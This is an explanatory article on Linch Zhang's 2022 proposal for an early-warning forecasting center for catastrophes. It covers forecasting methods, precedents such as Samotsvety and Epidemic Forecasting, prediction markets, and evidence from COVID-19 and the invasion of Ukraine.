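# Linch Zhang's proposal for an early-warning forecasting center

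## Background: short-range forecasts and long-term risks

An early-warning forecasting center is a hypothetical organization that would forecast catastrophes a few weeks before they became obvious and alert people who could act. Linchuan Zhang (2022) proposed it in *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, posted on 14 March 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion board of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Zhang, who goes by Linch, was then a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organization close to the movement. He envisioned a large organization, private by default, whose first readers would be EA funders and others in the movement who could respond. Pandemics were his clearest case. He thought AI was potentially more important but could say less about how early warning would work there.

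### Forecasting by judgment

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of an event by weighing history, news, expert opinion and whatever statistics exist. People use it for questions such as whether a border war will draw in a neighbor, because nobody has a model of such events comparable to meteorologists' physical models of the atmosphere. Much of what researchers know about judgmental forecasting comes from tournaments, in which organizers ask many people the same questions ("Will X happen by 1 June?") and score their forecasts once the outcomes are known.

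The best-known entrant in such a tournament is the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran in a competition set up by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Each year the project named its best volunteers "superforecasters" and put them in teams for the next year. The term now covers anyone whose tournament record is far better than most participants'. In *Forecasting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Muehlhauser (2020) describes superforecasters as the most accurate 1–2% and announces that Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, had hired a company of them to publish predictions about the new virus.

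Tetlock's project also tried a prediction market, another way to pool opinions. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the market's estimate of the event's probability is about 30%.

A good forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events to which she assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. But calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose five of ten events happen. Ann gives every event 50%. Bea gives 80% to five events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Bea's forecasts are far more informative. The Brier score, which reflects this difference, is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Ann's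 gap is always 0.5, so her score is 0.25. Bea is off by 0.2 on eight events and by 0.8 on two, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

The score is nearly useless for judging forecasts of very rare events, at least over a few years. If one forecaster gives nuclear war next month 1 chance in 100, another gives it 1 in 10,000, and no war comes, their scores on that question differ by only about 0.0001. So anyone who relies on a forecaster's probability for a catastrophe is mostly trusting that skill on ordinary questions carries over to rare ones.

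### A week or a decade

Zhang began by noting that most forecasting work, in EA and outside it, concerns what he called short-range questions, from about a week to about three years ahead, while people who argue for the value of forecasting mostly appeal to forecasts ten years ahead or much more. Many of these people are longtermists, who hold that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority and worry most about existential risks, which are events that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Short-range forecasts can seem irrelevant to someone who wants to shape the next century.

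In *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, Zhang argued that better short-range forecasting can reduce existential risk by itself. He didn't want to depend on research eventually turning short-range skill into long-range skill. In the last month before a catastrophe, whether it will happen is a short-range question, even if the catastrophe would matter for centuries. He wanted more accurate predictions, many more hours of forecasting, and questions that bear more directly on decisions. He thought these improvements required better ways of organizing the people and the data, not a breakthrough in forecasting methods.

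Zhang thought EAs should work on both short- and long-range forecasting, but he set long-range forecasting aside because he did not know whether anyone can do well on the long-range questions that matter, or whether the existing tools suit them. In a companion post, *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future*, he added that he couldn't see how to tell efficiently whether a new method was helping. Feedback on long-range forecasts is slow, since a forecaster who answers a hundred questions about 2050 has to wait until then for a score, rather than the three months it would take for questions about the next quarter.

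The records of public forecasting sites are weak evidence of how well people can forecast the long term. Sempere (2021) reported in *Forecasting Newsletter* on an analysis by the blogger niplav of two such sites, PredictionBook and Metaculus. On any given question, earlier predictions were generally less accurate than later ones. But predictions were more accurate on questions with a longer time between writing and resolution, perhaps because those questions were easier or because people took more care over them. A good average on long questions may therefore reflect which questions people chose to ask rather than skill at long-range forecasting.

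Zhang also separated his general claim, that short-range forecasting is useful to longtermists, from his proposal for a center, which was only one way of making it useful. A reader could accept the claim and still reject the center. Once established, the center could also take on long-range questions.

### A very large project from a small team

Rethink Priorities was growing fast when Zhang wrote his proposal. In its review of 2022, it reported spending of about $7.5 million and 58 permanent staff, 32 of them hired that year, with animal welfare and longtermism each taking 36% of research time. Zhang had joined in October 2020 and worked on forecasting and AI governance. In early 2022 he took charge of a new General Longtermism team. Snodin explains in *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy* that this team later became the Existential Security Team.

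The team, which averaged about five full-time people that year, looked for "megaprojects", projects that could spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year and had a decent chance of reducing existential risk at scale. It imagined such a project 5 to 20 years on, then worked backwards to the grants, research and founders that might bring it about. This is why Zhang described a mature organization of 50 to 1,000 people in some detail but said little about what anyone should do in the first year. He expected reality to turn out very differently, and offered the detail as something to aim at and criticize.

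Zhang suggested that readers assume none of the ideas were his. They had been circulating among EA forecasters for some time, and he hadn't kept track of whose they were. He wrote that the post was mainly valuable as "a distillation". The people who commented on drafts included Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, who belonged to Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Zhang cited as a precedent.

### Two precedents

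Zhang named two earlier efforts of the kind he wanted, but said both dealt with events much less pivotal than the ones he had in mind.

The first was Epidemic Forecasting, which Jan Kulveit started early in the COVID-19 pandemic, leaving his AI alignment work for a year. Writing as Jan K, he recalls expecting academic epidemic modelers to serve decision-makers poorly. He thought they would keep raw results to themselves, work for prestigious clients such as the American and British health authorities, and base their models on confirmed cases instead of estimates of actual infections. He spent about two weeks trying to persuade better-placed people to act, then recruited colleagues from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and friends from the Czech EA group.

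The team had superforecasters estimate unknown quantities, such as the true number of infections, for a few countries. Simple mathematical models extended those estimates to the rest of the world, and a large epidemic model projected the outbreak forward. Visitors to the public website could compare projections for a mild response, a strong one or none. Kulveit cared about this comparison because a government needs to know what would follow from each option, and a forecast that already includes a guess about its response is hard for it to use.

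The team received more requests than it could handle. It advised several state-level governments in Pakistan and joined a modeling consortium of the Africa CDC, the continent's public health agency, but turned away the health ministry of a country of more than 100 million people. *Science* accepted the team's paper on which restrictions worked. Kulveit, who took part in the work, estimates that these efforts, together with his advice to the Czech government and his public writing there, made up between a large portion and a majority of EA's impact on COVID in the first 18 months. He also acknowledges that some of the work achieved little. For example, the team joined a group advising a vaccine manufacturer on where to hold trials, which go faster where infections are common, but the virus was soon common in so many places that the choice hardly mattered.

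Zhang is listed among the project's many contributors, so he knew it first-hand. The project matches only half of what he proposed, because the team guided decisions in a crisis that was already under way. Kulveit did see the crisis coming earlier than most, but he used that foresight to bet against the stock market, making a tenfold return in two weeks.

Samotsvety came closer. Its main founders were Yagudin, Lifland and Nuño Sempere, according to *Samotsvety Forecasting*, a short entry on the Forum. In 2020 the three won the first season of CSET-Foretell as a team. The forecasting platform was run from a Washington policy center and later renamed INFER. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* gives the team's relative score that season as −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up (more negative is better). In 2021 the team scored −3.259, against −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the platform's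 own "Pro Forecasters", who had been offered $200 a month each. Sempere individually came fifth of 646 in the first season. On Good Judgment Open, the three founders' Brier scores were roughly a quarter to a third below the median.

On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) published a forecast for people wondering whether to leave large cities. Eight forecasters, five of them from the group, estimated the chance of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month. A simple version of their model multiplies four numbers:

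- the chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO that month, 0.067%
- the chance that such an exchange would reach London, 18%
- the chance that an informed person would fail to get out beforehand, 25%
- the chance that a bomb on London would kill someone who had stayed, 78%

The product is about 24 in a million. For a person with 50 years left to live, that is about ten hours of expected life lost. Samotsvety thought the hassle and lost work of leaving would outweigh that loss, and did not recommend it. Some readers were considering whether to leave. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), published the same day as Zhang's post, the blogger Scott Alexander turned to the forecast after declining a friend's invitation to a refuge in an empty part of Northern California.

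The forecast included a short-range question, a probability and a decision, much as Zhang wanted, but the probability was uncertain. The eight answers ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million. The group dropped the highest and lowest and combined the rest using the geometric mean of the odds, which gave 24 in a million. With those two included, the result would have been 3.1. A nuclear expert who reviewed the forecast gave an estimate about ten times higher. The group replied that this was mostly because he doubted that informed people would get away in time and because he had combined other people's estimates badly. The advice to stay put probably holds despite most of this uncertainty, since even the most pessimistic of the eight answers implied a loss of only about two days of life. The difference between 3 and 24 in a million would matter more to an organization that sends an alert when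 a probability crosses a fixed threshold.

### Other uses for forecasters

The companion post, published the same day, lists things forecasters could do for longtermists besides staffing a warning center. Researchers could hand some of their questions to outside forecasters, who may be more accurate on them and whose time is usually worth less. Zhang thought this was the easiest idea to try, and Rethink Priorities had already run a nuclear risk tournament with Metaculus. Grantmakers could ask forecasters to predict what a panel of evaluators would say about a project five years after funding, and use the forecast to help decide whether to fund it. He thought neither the software nor the categories for such evaluations were ready.

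Large public tournaments could train forecasters and reveal the good ones, some of whom might later join the center or turn out to be good at research or grantmaking. Forecasting could also help with outreach. If forecasters with famous track records published estimates of existential risk, students and policymakers would have a reason to take the subject seriously that did not depend on trusting EAs. As Zhang partly concedes, this only works if the estimates are close to what longtermists already believe. Superforecasters who thought the risks were tiny would persuade the same audience not to take the subject seriously. Zhang lists high-quality long-range forecasting last and calls it "the dream".

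Zhang was much less sure about teaching the general public to forecast. He put the chance that this would do more good than harm at about 60%, while the people he talked to seemed closer to 80–90%. He worried that people trying to prevent existential catastrophes already take forecasting unusually seriously, so if average forecasters are easier to improve than the best ones, a general improvement would reduce their advantage over everyone else. A commenter on *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future* sided with the higher estimate, noting that the answer depends on how much reducing these risks requires coordination with other institutions, and on whether people need to be especially altruistic to want to avoid a catastrophe. If altruists ought to keep their advantage in forecasting, the center's forecasts should stay private unless someone has a good reason to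 release them.

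## How the center would work

Zhang modeled the center on a hedge fund, a private investment firm that tries to price assets more accurately than other traders do. In *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, he emphasized that these firms turn huge amounts of information, from tidy datasets to news, into precise prices. The center would turn the same kind of information into probabilities on questions that matter to EA and send them directly to the movement's main decision-makers.

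The analogy is weakest on feedback. A fund that misprices things loses money, usually soon enough to learn from it. The center could score its forecasts on everyday questions, but decades might pass without any of the catastrophes it exists to forecast. Accurate forecasts would also bring in no revenue, so the center would depend on donors, and in most years it would give them only low probabilities of catastrophe.

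### Who would work there

Zhang envisioned a staff of 50 to 1,000, and even 50 would be large for this field. *Sentinel*, which describes the small organization that later took up a similar idea, lists five forecasters, all part-time.

Zhang thought high pay, prestige and the importance of the work would attract forecasters, and he suggested three ways to pick them. The center could hire as hedge funds do, looking for clever, quantitative people who are good at math puzzles. It could look at how candidates had done in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. Once researchers know which traits are associated with skill at short-range forecasting, it might also test for those.

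There is good evidence for choosing forecasters by their track records. Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021), in *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, write that the most notable jump in accuracy in research on superforecasters comes from spotting talent. They report that candidates must forecast at least 100 questions on the public site Good Judgment Open and then pass a three-month trial. Few people have done that much work, so a large center would probably have to hire some forecasters for their general ability and train them.

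Most of the staff would not forecast, just as most people at a trading firm don't trade. Data engineers would build feeds from new sources, and analysts would study the results. Some people would read the news as their job. Others would manage projects, run the office, talk to the people who receive the forecasts, or write questions.

Good forecasting questions are hard to write. Yagudin and colleagues give the example of predicting which party will control the US Senate after an election. Asking whether Democrats will hold more than half the seats ignores the vice president's tie-breaking vote, independents who side with a party, and members who often vote against their own party. Even if the question writer specifies how to treat each of these, the resulting question may be precise but still not useful to anyone.

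Zhang's own experience suggests that the staff who deal with readers would matter too. He paid a consultancy called Sage to write forecasting questions about the main points of disagreement in his post. He later told a commenter that Sage had written some but he had never got around to reviewing them.

### From a pneumonia report to an alert

Zhang illustrated the daily work with a pandemic that begins in Wuhan. Long before the outbreak, "cold teams" of forecasters answer a standing list of questions, revisiting each every 3 to 12 months. They estimate the chance that a pandemic with a 100% fatality rate will occur next year, and the chance of one that comes from China, from Wuhan or from a virus. Most of these estimates will be tiny and barely change, but the center can start from them when something happens.

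If hospitals in Wuhan reported unusually many pneumonia cases, or researchers at a laboratory fell sick, "signal teams" watching the news and data feeds would tell their colleagues which probabilities this affected. "Hot teams" would then revise those probabilities, aiming to finish within 24 hours. If the danger still seemed real, the center would move people off other work to find out whether a pandemic was starting or this was another false alarm.

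The center would alert someone who could act once the overall probability passed a preset alert threshold. Zhang's example was Open Philanthropy, which would decide what to do while the center kept updating its forecast. Zhang also allowed for an alert if "judgemental factors swing the balance".

The forecasters also need an exact definition of the event. In a footnote, Zhang tentatively suggested a "disease with a R0 > 4, a 100% fatality rate, and no known cure" that has infected more than 1,000 people. R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. If R0 is 4, one case leads to 4 more, then 16, then 64, and the fifth round of infections adds 1,024. If each round takes a week, the disease reaches Zhang's threshold of 1,000 people in about five weeks and a million people in about ten.

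The definition is very strict about severity. COVID-19 would not have met it, and neither would a disease that killed 90% of the people it infected. It also depends on the share of infected people who die, which is hard to know early in an outbreak, when many patients have neither died nor recovered. To give useful warning, the center would have to alert people to a disease that was likely to meet the definition, before anyone could confirm that it did.

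Zhang could not write the equivalent list of questions for AI because nobody knew which events would serve as warning indicators, the observable signs that a crisis or turning point is becoming more likely. He hoped that researchers would become much less confused about this over the following ten years. If the center grew in the meantime, it would already have trained forecasters by the time the questions were ready.

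### Where to set the threshold

Zhang named no figure for the threshold. A made-up example, not his, shows why it is hard to pick one. Suppose the chance of such a pandemic is 1 in 1,000 per year. The signal teams raise an alarm in 90% of real cases, but they also raise a false one in 1% of weeks, or about once every two years. Over 1,000 years, they would raise 0.9 real alarms on average and about 520 false ones (1% of 52,000 weeks), so only about 1 in 580 alarms would be real.

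An alarm still raises the estimated chance that a pandemic is starting to about 90 times the usual 1 in 52,000 for any given week. The hot teams can then examine the few alarms much more closely than anyone could examine every week's news. If their check confirms 95% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, about six alarms would get through every 1,000 years, and each would have about a 14% chance of being real.

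That calculation assumes the hot teams' mistakes are independent of the signal teams'. If both teams rely on the same misleading hospital report, the check adds little. A hot team therefore needs to find new evidence, for example by calling a doctor in the city, more than it needs to give a second opinion on the old evidence.

Whether 14% is high enough depends on what the recipient would do. An alert is worth sending if the probability of a real crisis, multiplied by the benefit of a timely warning, outweighs the burden of reacting. If a funder would only call a few experts, a chance of 1 in 580 may be enough. If hundreds of people would leave their jobs, alerts at that level would produce about five false alarms a decade, and people would soon stop responding. The center might do better with several thresholds, each tied to a different response, than with the single one Zhang described.

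Any threshold also requires forecasters to be able to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. That ability is doubtful if the result depends as heavily on how someone combines a few answers as it did in Samotsvety's nuclear forecast.

### Why a firm and not a market

EAs could instead have set up a prediction market, which also turns scattered information into a probability. Zhang thought large markets would probably be a big improvement on the status quo, but he expected them to involve a lot of redundancy and waste forecasters' time compared with an ideal arrangement. He also doubted that a market was the best way to organize a small group (tentatively, fewer than 1,000 people), and pointed out that very few companies organize themselves internally as markets. He thought a market would work better than a firm only at very large scales, by avoiding bureaucratic bloat.

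He also mentioned limited evidence against the quality of small markets, crediting Misha Yagudin for the point. Yagudin and colleagues' findings from a few months earlier are stronger evidence that such markets are expensive than that they are inaccurate. They name more than two dozen companies that had tried prediction markets, and found that most of the trials were short. Google's market stopped when its main advocates left, though the company later started another. Staff time is expensive. If 20 employees earning $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a question, the forecast costs $1,000 to $40,000.

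The forecasts were often good. Studies that Yagudin and colleagues cite found that company markets with only 20 to 60 traders did strikingly well, and that markets at three firms had a mean squared error up to 25% lower than experts' forecasts. But Yagudin and colleagues suspect that academics overstate the benefits because promising results help their careers. Very small groups may do worse. In *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, Chen, Fine and Huberman studied markets with fewer than 15 participants and warned that the usual problems of such markets get worse when there are few traders and they are inexperienced.

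The best evidence for Zhang's choice is a direct comparison in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Pavel Atanasov, Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities, alone or in teams, on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then corrected the combined forecast for miscalibration. The advantage of stating probabilities was largest at the start of long-running questions, when a cold team would be working.

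According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the teams had up to 15 members, and none of the participants were superforecasters. The center's selected staff might well do better, but selecting traders could improve a market too. *Against prediction markets*, a post otherwise skeptical of them, raises the possibility of a market open only to superforecasters.

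Large markets have a strong record on elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that prices on Kalshi, a large exchange, beat every poll-based forecaster in the 2024 US presidential and Senate races. The polling site FiveThirtyEight was more accurate only in House districts, where few people traded. This fits Zhang's view that markets need scale, and the argument in *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) that a market corrects its errors only if informed traders are willing to trade.

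Prediction markets give traders little reason to bet on rare catastrophes. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a terrible pandemic occurs trades at 1 cent, and a trader thinks it is worth a tenth of that. To profit, she must tie up 99 cents until the deadline to gain 1 cent. Someone who thinks human extinction is more likely than the price implies has even less reason to bet, since she could never collect. In a comment on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, the head of the Forecasting Research Institute says that markets give poor incentives for low-probability forecasts and also discourage traders from sharing their reasoning.

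A funder could subsidize trading on such questions. But a commenter on Zhang's post argued that people won't invest much in these markets until they are confident of getting cost-effective answers to crucial questions, and that the markets won't produce good answers until someone invests. The growth of commercial markets has not obviously solved this problem. *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts trading on Kalshi at about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but about $68 billion of that involved parlays, bets that pay only if several outcomes all happen. The center would face the same problem, since its donors would also want to see useful answers before paying for hundreds of staff.

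Zhang's remaining reasons for a private firm concern secrecy. Forecasters who study how a pandemic could kill everyone may come across information hazards, meaning true information that could do harm if it spread. A public market shows its prices to everyone and rewards people who trade on secrets. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) reports that a firm traced the $2.4 million to accounts that won 98% of their bets on the war. Anyone watching such trades might have learned something about military plans. Privacy would also let the center wait to decide whether to publish a forecast, which it could not take back once published.

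These are reasons not to run a public market, but the center could run one among its own staff and keep the prices secret. Zhang's case against an internal market rests on his view that markets suit only very large groups, and on the evidence about small ones. Keeping forecasts private would also prevent outsiders from correcting the center's mistakes or checking its record. Zhang noted that the center could still release its less sensitive forecasts, which would help with both problems.

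### Three variants

Zhang sketched three variants of the center that he found promising, while warning that they might do more harm than good. One would add an open-source intelligence (OSINT) arm, whose analysts would study publicly available material on topics of unusual importance to EA. The center would then produce some of its own evidence instead of relying on others' reports. Zhang thought this might also help with recruitment. He worried that governments would see a private intelligence service as a threat. Officials who spied on the center might pay more attention to its warnings, but he guessed that their attention would be harmful on balance. He would have published few of the results, though the secrecy might alarm governments even more.

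Another variant would pair the center with a crisis response unit. Most of the unit's members would do very little work for it until an emergency. Zhang wanted somebody to act on the forecasts, because he thought EAs had largely wasted their early insight into COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine. The *Sentinel Funding Memo* describes a similar pairing, in which a foresight team alerts a reserve team when it judges a risk high enough. Zhang gave no specific objection to this variant. False alarms would be a serious problem, since people with other jobs will put up with only so many. The center would also have to hire for two different kinds of work, and good forecasters may not be good at responding to emergencies.

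The center could instead belong to a national government, most likely the US government. This would give officials better information and give the response to a crisis government backing. But Zhang doubted that a government would agree. People had been trying for years to interest governments in forecasting, with limited success, despite good evidence for it. Penn Today reports that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat those of the US intelligence community by about 30%. Government interest had revived somewhat. Lawfare quotes Morgan Muir, a deputy director of national intelligence, announcing a new crowdsourced forecasting tool for analysts and policymakers.

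Even if a government agreed, EAs would have less say over which questions the center studied and how anyone responded to the answers. They might also lose their advantage in foresight on the questions they care about most, and the government might use a warning to benefit itself at other countries' expense. Zhang's best guess was that these downsides outweighed the benefits, though he thought the idea deserved more research.

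## Would a few weeks' warning help? The argument and the objections

Zhang's argument for the center depends on lead time, the days or weeks between a warning and when people would otherwise recognize the crisis. In *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, he imagined a version of COVID-19 that killed everyone it infected. He thought that with two to three weeks' notice, most effective altruists working on biosecurity and many others would probably drop everything to try to stop it. Some would go into seclusion, and some would try to tell friends in government. He expected a similar argument to hold for great power conflict and nanotechnology, though he hadn't thought much about either.

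The argument needs four premises:

1. Some catastrophes give signs weeks before most people recognize them.
2. Skilled forecasters would read those signs sooner than others.
3. The warning would reach people who are able to act, and they would act on it.
4. Their actions would do enough good to justify the cost of the center.

Zhang did not defend these one by one, and the leading critic in the comments objected that Zhang had asserted that short-range forecasting is useful without showing it. The critic found only one argument for it, that people can use forecasts to know when they need to act. The critic asked for more questions worth forecasting, examples of useful actions that would be impossible without the lead time, and an estimate of what those actions are worth, which could be used to calculate the cost-effectiveness of better forecasts.

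Another reader agreed that the argument rested entirely on a single hypothetical case, but was glad to see someone examine one in depth. The critic replied that the case was worth examining but that the post hadn't really done so. Zhang conceded that his title misdescribed the post, which was closer to an "argument via a single extended hypothetical example". People who read his drafts had raised the same problem, but he hadn't thought of a better title and preferred publishing to waiting. He then changed the title, which corrected the description but did not strengthen the argument. Sage's questions did not strengthen it either, since he never reviewed them.

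Evidence for the premises has to come from elsewhere, and a good deal of it comes from the two crises Zhang mentioned, COVID-19 and the Russian invasion of Ukraine.

### Signs in advance

Both crises came with plenty of warning. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 officials and other insiders, describes how US agencies watched Russian troops gather near Ukraine from September 2021. In November, President Biden sent his CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow. When Burns returned, Biden asked whether Putin would invade, and Burns said yes. The invasion came three and a half months later. Few Russians knew the plan, but the preparations were too large to hide, and anyone could see some of the troops on commercial satellite images. The World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 2,798 cases of the virus by 27 January 2020, according to Good Judgment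 Open (2020), and more than 200,000 by 19 March.

Similar signs also appear when no catastrophe follows. In 2014, US health officials projected that there could be a million Ebola cases by the end of the year, but there were about 30,000. In April 2021, an earlier Russian buildup alarmed Biden enough that he called Putin and offered a summit. Putin then gave a milder speech than expected, and the army announced that its exercises were over. An alert that month would have looked like a false alarm until Russia invaded Ukraine ten months later. Warnings can also prevent what they predict, as may have happened with Ebola, so the center would often be unable to tell its successes from its mistakes.

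Zhang's imaginary virus makes a weaker case for the center than COVID-19 does in one way. Governments were slow to react to COVID-19 partly because most patients recovered. If all 2,798 of those early patients had been dying, governments would hardly have needed forecasters to recognize the danger. The deadlier the disease, the shorter the center's lead over everyone else is likely to be, unless the disease kills slowly enough to spread widely first.

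Even a little warning could matter a lot. If infections quadruple every week, people who respond one week earlier face a quarter as many new infections, and people who respond three weeks earlier face one sixty-fourth as many.

### Who sees them first

The best-known forecasters did badly on COVID-19. On 20 February 2020, Tetlock's superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the WHO would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. Two weeks after making that forecast, they saw no reason to change it, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. One miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a 3% probability sometimes happen. But the center would exist to answer this sort of question, and that was when an answer would have been most useful.

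Investors did no better, as the stock market reached a record high on 12 February. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, written that April, Scott Alexander concluded that predicting the scale of the pandemic in mid-February was really hard. He thought the people who responded well mostly did so without thinking a pandemic was more likely than others did. On 6 February, for example, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, then advised people to buy food and supplies.

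If Alexander is right, the center could be useful even when its forecasters think a disaster is unlikely. With an alert threshold of 1%, a 3% forecast would have triggered an alert. But readers would have learned little from that alert that they couldn't have learned from Piper for free.

Forecasters did better on Ukraine, though they saw the invasion coming much later than US intelligence did. The forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion at 44% at the end of January 2022 and 49% on 2 February, according to Alexander's *Ukraine Warcasting*. *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine* gives a later figure of 65%. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, was at 36% on 14 February, ten days before the invasion. Metaculus also seemed to do better than the superforecasters, but Alexander couldn't tell whether this was only because the questions were worded differently.

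Much of what these forecasters knew came from Washington, which was declassifying its intelligence at an unusual rate. They contributed by judging how far to believe it. That takes skill, since French and German agencies looked at the same troop movements and concluded that Putin was bluffing. But it would not have given the center any lead over the CIA. An open-source intelligence arm could have studied satellite images itself but not intercepted the Russian army's messages.

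A review by the consultancy Arb, as summarized by Astral Codex Ten, calls it a misconception that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by about 30%. The study behind that claim compared the Good Judgment Project's best method of combining forecasts with the intelligence community's, and part of the advantage came from the method rather than the people. The center could use the same method, but so could an intelligence agency, so the 30% figure doesn't establish that the center would forecast better.

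### Getting someone to act

EAs saw COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine coming earlier than most people, but Zhang admits that they did little with the knowledge. Before COVID-19 spread widely, some bought food, hand sanitizer and masks, but very few bet against the relevant stocks or did much to slow the outbreak. Some foresaw the invasion and bet on it, but they did not plan an evacuation of EAs in Ukraine until the war had started.

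This counts against his argument, because he expected these people to drop everything. They believed the warning, so better forecasts alone would not have fixed the problem. Perhaps they would respond differently if a disease could kill everyone, or if they had a plan ready. Kulveit's work on Epidemic Forecasting suggests that a few people who take the initiative can do a lot. But he had to spend two weeks finding out that nobody better placed would do the work, and a response unit might have saved him that time.

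Governments can do far more than EAs, but they are harder to convince. In mid-November 2021, the British defense secretary told President Zelensky that Russia would invade and that only the timing was uncertain. CIA director William Burns flew to Kyiv in January with details of the plan, including a plot to kill Zelensky. A week later, Zelensky released a video telling Ukrainians not to listen to people who predicted war. He feared that panic would wreck the economy and bring down the country even without an invasion.

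Other European governments remembered the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003. The Americans often concealed the sources of their most sensitive information, and one foreign minister told Taipei Times that they had asked allies to take their word for it. Worries about information hazards would often keep the center from showing its evidence, so it would have to ask for the same trust with much less authority than the CIA. Its EA readers might trust it anyway, but they don't have the power to order measures such as quarantining a city.

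Even a government that trusts its advisers can fail to use the time their warning gives it. On 5 October 2020, advisers told the Welsh government that it needed further restrictions. The government started a two-week lockdown on 23 October, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. This 18-day delay was about as long as the lead time Zhang hoped to gain.

The inquiry's account of the first wave is more encouraging for forecasters. In early 2020, Britain did so little testing that ministers did not understand how far the virus had spread. By 13 March, it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates. A credible estimate of infections two weeks earlier would have given ministers new information.

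### What a warning would have to be worth

Early action can save many lives. The UK Covid inquiry says that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July 2020. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* explains that this figure comes from 2021 modeling and equals 48% of first-wave deaths. The inquiry does not suggest that Britain's total pandemic toll, 227,000 deaths by 2023, would have been lower. The estimate is also for action by a government, which could do much more with an extra week than a charitable funder could.

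A correct warning can also lead to the wrong response. US officials expected Russia to win quickly, and they refused when Ukraine's defense minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked for more and better weapons at the Pentagon in November 2021. He compared his country to a neighbor with three days to live, who gets pity but no expensive medicine. Public forecasters also overestimated Russia. On the first day of the war, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April as high as 90%, but the city did not fall. Zhang wanted the center to help people choose a response as well as raise the alarm, and judging by the war, choosing a response could be harder.

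Zhang never estimated the center's cost-effectiveness, but invented numbers can give a sense of the scale. Suppose the center costs $40 million a year, enough for 200 people at $200,000 each. Suppose the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and the center would detect it in time in 90% of cases. Over 1,000 years, the center would spend $40 billion and give 0.9 real warnings on average. To break even, each real warning would have to do about $44 billion of good, before counting any harm from false alarms.

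This is less demanding than it sounds. A donor who could save a life for $5,000 elsewhere would want each real warning to save about 9 million lives. If the disease would otherwise kill everyone, that is about 0.1% of the people alive, and a longtermist who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction in the risk. But the result depends heavily on how likely the catastrophe is:

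| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Benefit needed per real warning | Lives, at $5,000 each | Share of people alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $44 billion | 9 million | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $440 billion | 89 million | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | $4.4 trillion | 890 million | 11% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $44 trillion | 8.9 billion | over 100% |

Nobody knows which row is right for a disease with a 100% fatality rate, and we can't work it out from forecasters' Brier scores. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the people who receive each detection didn't already know about it and that they act on it. If only half the detections came before everyone else noticed, and one in five of those led to useful action, each useful warning would have to do ten times as much good.

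However, the same staff could watch for many catastrophes, including ones that are less deadly but more likely. A smaller team that spent $1 million a year and detected the same share of catastrophes would also be easier to justify, because each real warning would need to do only about $1.1 billion of good in the 1-in-1,000 case. A large center is therefore worth the extra money only if it detects many more catastrophes than a small one or gives much earlier warning.

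### Warnings about AI

Zhang's plan for AI depended on researchers finding signs that come before a pivotal moment, such as a "point of no return". A benchmark score is easy to forecast and check, but it is a useful warning sign only if a crisis is much more likely after a high score than after a low one. Finding such signs therefore requires conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens.

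AI systems have progressed less on conditional questions than on ordinary forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still worse than the best superforecasters. The center would also need to know whether preventing the first event in a conditional question would make the second less likely, since an indicator can be a good warning sign without causing the second event. To study how well AI systems make this distinction, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

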